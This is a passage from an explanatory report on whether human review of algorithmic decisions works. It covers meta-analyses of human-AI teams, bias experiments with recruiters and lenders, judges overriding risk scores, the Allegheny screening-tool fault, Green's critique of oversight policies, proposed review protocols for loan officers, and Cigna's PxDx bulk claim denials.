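*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed alone and together. To compare results across different tasks, the analysis used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

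People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), as a loan officer does. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resemble review before a decision.

It mattered a great deal who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

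| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 in both. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, since only 10% of the final answers were wrong. In the hotel review task, where people alone did little better than chance, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

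This is a problem for human review as a legal safeguard, because organizations usually adopt a model when it predicts better than their staff. However, many of the experiments used crowdworkers or students on tasks with no consequences for anyone. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular bank.

Experiments with generative AI have found much the same. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for these experiments, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in these, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step themselves, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies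 or copied wrong numbers. Still, hardly any of the papers were in the earlier analysis, so the two findings are nearly independent.

Both analyses show that reviewers and models together tend to perform worse than a good model alone, which usually means that the reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected. Neither analysis measures catch rates directly.

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

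A main reason for requiring human review is to stop discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review does so. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

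One group decided without a model. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

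Yet even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The model's small influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination because the professionals' own preference for women was also small.

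The experiment offers mixed support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no model.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment with simulated recommendations from language models, found much closer agreement. In it, 528 online participants had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates about half the time when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. They favoured White candidates in 90% of cases when the software recommended only White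 candidates, and favoured non-White candidates about as often when it recommended only them.

Participants also followed the software when its bias was milder. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate condition on how three real language models had ranked identical work histories with different names. Participants in this condition favoured White candidates at nearly the same rate as the software did. Even those who said the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices towards them.

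Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. The American participants chose among equally qualified candidates, so the recommendation could serve as a tiebreaker. They had little time, nobody had warned them that the software might be biased, and they were not recruited as professionals. Since every recommended candidate could do the job, no single choice was clearly wrong, and a reviewer who saw one file at a time would have no error to catch.

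### Judges who overrode risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. Reformers expected these scores to reduce the number of people in jail. The field studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize found no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores.

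When judges departed from a recommendation, they often did so to detain someone the tool would have released. A 2019 study by Alex Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after the state introduced scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

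Suppose a tool correctly recommends release for 900 Black and 900 white defendants, and judges override 20% of these recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. The judges would wrongly detain 180 Black defendants and 90 white defendants, creating a disparity that was not in the tool's recommendations.

It is hard to prove that any one of these overrides was wrong, because a jailed defendant cannot show that she would have come to her hearing, and the judge may have known something that the score leaves out. The same difficulty affects the law on oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that automation bias is hard to establish where the correct outcome is uncertain or disputed, and that expert testimony is probably the only workable proof for now. The pattern of overrides across many cases is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why judges would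 so often have better private reasons to detain Black defendants than others with the same score.

### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

The best evidence for reviewers comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's earlier contact with public services. The riskiest reports carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

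The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs. For example, database queries returned zero for events that had happened. Most scores were still close to the correct values, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and corrected versions.

Workers used the tool, since they began to investigate more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones. But they did not always follow its scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Reports that should have received the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated however low their displayed score was.

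The investigations partly supported the workers' judgement. In the same range of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Opening a case is the agency's own decision, so it does not prove that a child was in danger, but it is better evidence than agreement with a recalculated score.

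The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones, which made them little more than 1.3 times as likely to override a mistaken label as a correct one. Overriding a correct label was not necessarily an error, because the county also expected workers to consider what the caller had said and whether someone had recently visited the family. If every such override had been an error, review of these labels would have reduced errors only if more than about four in ten labels were mistaken.

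### Which errors a reviewer can see

The Allegheny workers were well placed to catch this fault. They had heard the call, which the software did not use, and they could open the family's records and see the events that the software had counted as zero. They had also done the job for years before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages helped. They add that the tool displayed only a score, and that a neat summary of the faulty inputs might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the original records.

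Ana's loan officer is in a similar position if she can open the payment history, which contains the false entry. But no reviewer can use the file to detect an error caused by a later chance event, such as a borrower losing her job. Suppose three quarters of the model's errors at Ana's bank are like this. Even a reviewer who found every other error would have a catch rate of 25%. To break even at a ratio of 11.5, she could wrongly override at most about 2.2% of the right outputs.

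The studies' results may conflict partly because reviewers in Allegheny were correcting facts, while judges who override a risk score are mostly replacing one forecast with another.

The advantage of experience may not last. Psychologists have warned since the 1980s that people lose skills when a machine takes over most of a task, and that the part left to them is often the hardest. An officer who joins the bank after it adopts the model may never have practiced approving applicants from the payment history alone and seeing who repaid. A bank could measure a catch rate of 60% in the first year and have no reason to expect the same in the tenth. Experiments that last half an hour cannot detect this loss of skill, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether newly hired screeners would have done as well.

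### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three kinds are flawed because most research finds that people cannot carry out the oversight these policies describe.

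His second objection is that the policies do harm by making bad systems acceptable. If an agency doesn't trust a model to decide without frequent corrections, he says, it should improve the model or stop using it. Requiring human review lets the agency keep using the model without making that choice.

One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his COMPAS score. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. He argues that if the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

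Human review also shifts blame from the people who buy and sell a system to the people who check its output. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and sold the system were more responsible than the detective.

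The error formula supports him here. Suppose the system produces 1,000 matches, of which 960 are false, and officers reject 80% of the false ones without ever rejecting a true one. That would be excellent review by the standard of any study above, but it still leaves 192 false matches and 40 true ones, so 83% of the people the police go on to treat as suspects are the wrong people. Review that passes the break-even point improves a system, but the system may still be unfit for use.

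Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and respects people's rights. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they do the job well and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then review this document, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. Green does not want to ban government algorithms or run them without people. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) makes the similar but narrower argument that organizations should use human monitors only where tests have shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

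Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to the language companies use. In *Humanwashing*, they object to the phrase "human in the loop" for systems where nobody has shown that the human has any effect. They compare it to the "green" labels that firms put on products to look environmentally friendly.

### Whether better review would give better results

The main reply to Green is that the studies tested poor review. The EDPS says that when a person fails to prevent harm, the cause is frequently an inadequate set-up or a lack of control over the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw grades but could not question the applicants. In follow-up interviews, some complained that they had no guidance on when to override the model and no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. People are unlikely to become good reviewers under those conditions.

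Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the model's output has improved results in experiments, as Green accepts. Dividing the work so that the person and the model each do the part they are better at may also help. In their first analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether this helps. In their second, they found that people and AI did better together where there was some division of labour, although the experiments may have differed in other ways.

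Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Telling staff to consider factors other than the prediction may not help either. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

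Green's argument is strong when the reviewer second-guesses a forecast, but weaker when she checks facts or listens to the person concerned. Ana's officer can see that a payment belongs to another customer without being better than the model at predicting default. Green mentions the Allegheny study in one sentence and contrasts it with a study in which a model's errors made experts' judgements worse. He doesn't ask whether the experts in the two studies had the same chance to find out that the model was wrong.

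The two sides disagree mainly about what an organization should do while the evidence is missing. Defenders of review tend to let it use its model and improve the review over time, while Green would make it wait for the evidence. His position seems right for decisions that can put someone in jail or take away a child, because the mistakes an organization makes while it learns harm the people affected. Requiring public approval of every model a bank uses would be excessive, but a supervisor could still ask what share of the model's errors the bank's reviewers catch and how often they wrongly override it.

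A bank can estimate both how often its officers catch mistakes and how often they wrongly override the model. To estimate the catch rate, it could insert 200 files with known mistakes into the officers' normal queue without telling them which ones. If they correct 120, the catch rate is about 60%, with a typical sampling error of 3.5 percentage points. To estimate wrongful overrides, it could add 1,000 old files for which the model was right and the outcome is known, and count how many decisions the officers change. An estimate of 1% would have a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points.

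The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, or the bank could overestimate its reviewers. A duplicated income or another customer's missed payment is easy to plant and fairly easy to find. It is much harder to plant a case where the data are correct but the model weighs them badly, so the test will probably overstate the catch rate for such errors.

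## What a reviewer can check with each kind of model

An officer can easily tell that a missed payment belongs to another customer once she looks at the right entry. An interpretable model shows her which entries to look at first and how a correction would change the result. A deep model gives her a result to compare with her own, so she has to review the two kinds of model differently.

### Checking a refusal by formula

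Tomas's card use, missed payment and new account added 1.35, 0.80 and 0.50 to his log-odds of default, bringing them to 0.65. This is a probability of 0.66, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. A loan officer reviews the refusal before it goes out.

She can see that correcting a single entry will reverse the refusal only if it lowers the total by more than 0.65. The new account added less than that, so she checks the other two first. She asks for the payment record and finds that Tomas paid on time but the lender credited the money to another customer. Without the missed payment, his log-odds are 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15, his probability of default falls to 0.46, and the lender approves the loan.

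She should also check entries that could reverse the refusal only in combination. Suppose Tomas did miss the payment, but his account is actually three years old and he uses 0.75 of his card limit, not 0.9. Correcting only one of these two errors leaves him above the threshold, but correcting both lowers his log-odds to −0.075 and his probability to 0.48, which reverses the refusal.

The rule may also not fit an applicant even when the data is correct. Suppose Tomas owes €900 on a card with a €1,000 limit, so his card use is correctly recorded as 0.9. The card company cut the limit from €5,000 last month when it discontinued the product. With the old limit, his card use would have been 0.18 and his probability of default 0.39. The lender counts high card use against applicants because it is often a sign that they depend on borrowed money, but Tomas is borrowing no more than before. The officer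 can approve the loan and identify card use as the misleading contribution.

She can also report which line of the formula went wrong and why, so that whoever maintains the model can correct it for every customer of that card company. They all have the same problem, and most of their files will go to other officers.

### Reviewing a deep model's output

Ana's officer sees an estimated risk of 14% and a limit of 10%. She can check the 23 entries in the file against the original documents, correct any mistakes and run the model again. If the bank has tested which entries, if corrected, would reverse the refusal, she can check those first, much as Tomas's officer does.

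Even if every entry is correct, she can't tell whether the model gave the missed payment a sensible weight or relied on a combination of facts that means nothing in Ana's case. Because she can't audit the reasoning, to review the decision properly she has to decide the case afresh from the payment history, the proof of income and whatever Ana tells her. She then compares her decision with the model's.

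She should ideally make her own decision before she sees the 14%, because the figure might influence her. According to the EDPS, some clinics that use AI to read scans encourage doctors to do this. Recording the first judgement also lets the bank measure how much the model influences its officers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use a standard measure called *weight of advice*:

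weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. If the officer first puts Ana's risk at 6%, sees the model's 14% and settles on 12%, the weight is 6 / 8 = 0.75. An officer whose weight is close to 1 in nearly every file has almost no influence on the final estimates. This may improve accuracy if the model predicts better than she does, but it is hard to call it genuine review.

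Reviewers may dislike having to remake every decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two sets of 41 student answers. The experts often checked every answer individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know how the system reached its marks and what it was good and bad at. These were small design workshops, but loan officers would probably recognize the complaint.

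For some tasks a reviewer cannot decide independently. If a deep model calculates a fraud score from patterns in thousands of card transactions, an officer who reads the same transactions may not know what to conclude. The EDPS mentions credit scores and job performance ratings as cases where people often have no natural baseline for judging the output independently, and considers interpretable models clearly better for them. In lending this depends on what the file contains. An officer can reach a decision from a payment history and a telephone call, but not from a single score supplied by another company.

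### Can an opaque model make review meaningless?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, considered this question in a 2019 series of blog posts. In *Automated Decision Making*, Binns and Gallo write that two features of complex AI systems, automation bias and lack of interpretability, could make a decision count as solely automated even though a person reviews it.

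Their argument depends on the reviewer's duty to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and a bare "14%, refuse" gives her very little to interpret. In a later post, *Fully automated decision making AI systems* (2019), they add that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to review or contest. If a model uses hundreds of features, an applicant may not know which to object to.

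The later post describes two kinds of mistake that applicants may have good reason to challenge. The first involves outliers, people so different from those in the training data that the model has learned little about anyone like them. The second comes from design choices, such as sorting ages into bands. Suppose a lender puts everyone aged 20 to 39 in one band, and an applicant is refused a week before her fortieth birthday. With a table of points, the officer can see that the band lowered her score by 15 points and ask whether one week should matter so much. If the developers fed the same bands into a deep network, the boundary could still determine the outcome, but the officer wouldn't be able to see that it had.

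Binns and Gallo are right about a reviewer whose job is to check the model's recommendation. Their argument is weaker if she decides the case afresh, because she can do that without interpreting the 14%. So a bank could use a deep model and still have genuine review, as long as its officers have enough evidence to decide without the model. Where they don't, as with the fraud score, genuine review seems impossible without an interpretable model.

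The posts were part of a consultation and set no rule. They say only that a lack of interpretability "could potentially" have this effect, and they advise organizations to plan for it when designing a system. British law has since changed. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's view that the new act replaces a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for comment in March 2026. In an accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

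Interpretability is no less relevant after the change. An officer who reviews an automated decision after a British applicant contests it sees the same unexplained 14% as a reviewer before the decision, and must likewise either find an error in the inputs or decide again from the evidence.

### The pneumonia model that counted asthma as good news

The best-known example of people finding a dangerous rule because they could read it comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia patients. Researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

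Another method in the study produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

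The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as training without the asthma patients. But they couldn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

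Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 patients from that project. They trained an additive model with terms for some pairs of features on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves again showed the asthma pattern, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate these two new patterns before removing either from the model, which is sensible because a surprising pattern can be true.

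Testing the model on held-back records would not have revealed the problem. Patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care, so a model that called them low-risk would have scored well. This is a serious objection to the argument that tested accuracy can replace understanding the model.

Once people find such a rule, they can change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an editing tool that removes the effect of asthma, so that the model treats these patients as having average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit, because their risk without special care may well be above average. It is hard to tell from the records how far above, since most of these patients did get special care, so a doctor has to decide what risk the model should assign.

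An organization that keeps a deep model could train an interpretable one on the same data and look for bad patterns in it, but finding none would not prove that the deep model is safe. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules did not cover them.

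The pneumonia example is weaker evidence about reviewing individual cases. The researchers found the asthma rule while comparing models, before any hospital used one on patients. A doctor who judged each case independently might also have admitted the patients with asthma. But she would have had to overrule the model for each of them, and the rule would have stayed in the model for every doctor who trusted its predictions.

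Reading the whole model also becomes impractical as it grows. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They listed the largest contributions for three patients instead of going through the whole model. The model gave one patient a 93% risk, mainly because of frequent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. A reviewer could check those stays against the hospital's records without reading every curve.

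### People who saw the formula and missed its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices using a simple linear model with either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions and all eight facts about each apartment.

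People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have done better if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the most surprising result, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which divided all prices by ten to resemble typical American prices.

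In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, they skipped the early estimates, and seeing the weights made them worse again. This effect essentially disappeared when the researchers added a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

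The participants were not estate agents, and the experiments tested only one type of model in one city, so a trained loan officer might do better. Still, the results are a good reason to ask for her own judgement before she sees the model's prediction, even if the model is interpretable. They also show that a visible formula is most useful to the people who build and test a model. The researchers could see the weight for bathrooms, predict which apartments the model would misprice, and design their test around them. A bank's developers could use a formula in the same way to find applicants whom the model will score wrongly.

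### Explanations and wrong advice

A reason given for a recommendation may convince a person even when the recommendation is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

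For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not improve on this (88%). In general, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged them, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could already judge these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues think these people may have noticed obvious mistakes and become more careful. If so, explanations are safer to give to people who already know the task.

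The main study used a deep language model, so its explanations were post hoc. But people also relied more on wrong answers in a pilot study without post hoc explanations, where the highlighted words came directly from the weights of a logistic regression model. Explanations written by an expert did not produce a significant improvement either. The EDPS describes a similar result from a 2021 experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

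### When a reason makes checking easy

Explanations often fail to help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer with little effort. In the paper's main example, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze. Someone told only "yes" must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

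Even a poor model can be useful if a reviewer can verify its answers. Suppose a reviewer solves 80% of problems alone and an AI solves 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. If she accepts its correct answers and solves 80% of the remaining problems herself, she is right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In all five results where people could verify the answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so this pattern supports their theory but is not an independent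 test of it.

According to Fok and Weld, a faithful explanation may not help with a single forecast. The lender uses exactly the weights in Tomas's formula, but a reviewer cannot tell from them whether he will repay. Fok and Weld think explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model or auditing it, which fits the pneumonia example.

A stated reason can still make it much easier to check the facts in a loan review. If the reason is "You missed a payment in March," the officer can look up the payment, and if Tomas made it on time, she has found an error. If he did miss it, that doesn't prove that he will default. The experiments with apartments and reviews did not plant false facts in the files, so they did not measure how much a stated reason helps an officer find one. It seems likely to help a good deal, but somebody should test it.

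Fok and Weld also question how researchers judge whether a person was right to follow a model. Two loan applicants may have identical files and receive identical predictions, and then one defaults and the other repays. It makes little sense to call the officer right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other. They propose asking whether she relied on the model when she could expect it to do better than she would. So when a model has a better record than Ana's officer, a general feeling of doubt is a poor reason for her to override it, and relevant information that the model lacked is a much better one.

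### Two review protocols

A bank could turn this evidence into instructions for its officers. With an interpretable model, the officer would work as follows:

1. Read the applicant's documents without looking at the calculation, and write down a provisional decision and anything unusual.
2. Open the calculation. Note how far the total is from the threshold and what each entry contributed, for or against the applicant.
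3. Check the entries against their sources, starting with any that could reverse the result alone. Then check whether several smaller errors could reverse it together.
4. Correct the mistakes and calculate the result again.
5. Ask the applicant about the entries that decided the case, and consider whether they mean what they usually mean.
6. Decide. To depart from the calculated result, name the contribution that is misleading, or the fact that the formula leaves out, and give the evidence.
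7. If the same problem could affect other people, report the rule to someone who can change it.

With a deep model, the officer needs enough evidence to decide without the model's help:

1. Open the file with the model's output hidden, and check the entries against the original documents.
2. Ask the applicant for any missing information that could matter.
3. Decide, and write down the evidence for the decision and an estimate of the risk.
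4. Run the model on the corrected file and look at its output.
5. If the two results differ, look again at the entries that would reverse the model's result, and look for relevant facts that the model did not have.
6. If such a fact explains the difference, decide accordingly. If nothing explains it, ask a second officer to decide from the file without seeing either result, and take her decision into account.
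7. Record the first decision, the model's output, the final decision and the reason for any change. Report groups of applicants about whom the officers and the model keep disagreeing.

The second officer's role is adapted from a version of what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, in which two people judge the same case independently. She is there for cases where two forecasts differ and nobody can find out why. If the bank's records show that such overrides do not pass the break-even point, the bank should tell its officers, but it can't forbid overrides without taking away the authority that makes the review genuine.

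Both protocols let an officer correct a false entry and take account of a month in hospital. They differ mainly in the last step, where Tomas's officer can report that the formula misreads a reduced card limit, while Ana's officer can report only that the model seems too harsh on, say, people who have recently changed jobs. The developers then have to test whether the model is too harsh on them and find out why.

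### The objection that human reasons are opaque too

When Ana's officer decides afresh, she replaces an unexplained 14% with her own judgement, and nobody can inspect how her brain reached it. One objection is therefore that if the bank may rely on her, rejecting a deep model because its reasoning is hidden is a double standard. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer quickly and justify it afterwards. The reasons in the officer's notes may therefore be a post hoc explanation, no more faithful than one from SHAP.

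This is largely true, but the bank needs only grounds that somebody else can check, which a figure of 14% alone does not provide. If the officer writes that Ana has earned €2,400 a month for three years and that the missed payment belongs to another customer, a colleague can check both statements against the documents, even if the officer's real reason was that Ana sounded honest on the phone.

A reviewer can verify a statement such as "the bank statement shows a missed payment in March" equally easily whether the officer or a language model wrote it. But either can leave out something that influenced the result. Both can give true and respectable grounds for a refusal that really depended on the applicant's accent or surname, and a reviewer who read only that file would not notice. Only a model like Tomas's rules this out for its own part of the decision, because its formula contains every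 influence on the total.

Human decision-makers have some advantages. Ana can ask the officer why a fact matters and give the officer a reason to change her mind, and the officer can be held responsible for her answer. The officer's prejudices affect only the files she handles, while a fault in the model affects every applicant. But a deep model is easier to examine in one respect, because an inspector can submit the same file twice with only the surname changed, and the first copy will not influence the model's answer to the second.

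## Workload, cost and rules that combine the two safeguards

An officer who decides Ana's case afresh has to read the payment history and telephone her. Suppose this takes 15 minutes and a large lender receives 1,000 applications a day. Deciding them all would take 250 hours a day, or about 36 officers working seven-hour days, not counting holidays and training. If one file in 20 also needs a second officer, because the first disagrees with the model and nobody can find out why, the lender would need two more officers.

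At €50 an hour, each review costs €12.50. That is little for a loan of €8,000, but more than a month's revenue from the €10 phone contract in the Austrian case. A lender can save money by reviewing only refusals. If it refuses 300 people a day, it needs 11 officers, but nobody checks the approvals for loans it should have refused. It could also save money by hiring only ten officers to review all 1,000 files. They would have about four minutes for each file, and the lender could still report that a person had reviewed every one.

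### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023 the American news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. The same reviews would have taken 10,000 hours at two minutes a claim and 75,000 hours at 15 minutes.

The software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), relies on a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them, not on a deep model. It flags any claim that does not match the list. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former employee said that signing 50 took ten seconds. A doctor could have understood the rule quickly, so opacity does not explain the lack of review.

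One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

ProPublica's account also explains why an insurer would want fast denials. Processing an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $150, Cigna would have lost money on each denial and would probably have kept paying the claims.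 Requiring proper review of small claims can therefore lead insurers to pay most of them, including some for tests that nobody needed.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said its doctors do not reject claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. It covers about 50 common, low-cost services, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Cigna says it pays correctly coded claims automatically and sends the others to a doctor for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. In AIS Health's *Facing Lawsuit, Cigna Defends Claims-Review Algorithm*, the company adds that it pays the "vast majority" of these claims automatically and that the review comes after treatment, so no patient goes without care.

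Much of this reply could be true without answering the complaint. The number of claims Cigna pays automatically doesn't show how carefully its doctors read the rest. A limit of 50 claims per batch is consistent with the former doctor's account, and a patient who has already had the test still gets the bill.

### The lawsuit and California's SB 1120

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the interpretation that this promise is kept "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

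At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six patients. The case continued on the grounds of breach of Cigna's duties as plan administrator and unfair competition under California law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

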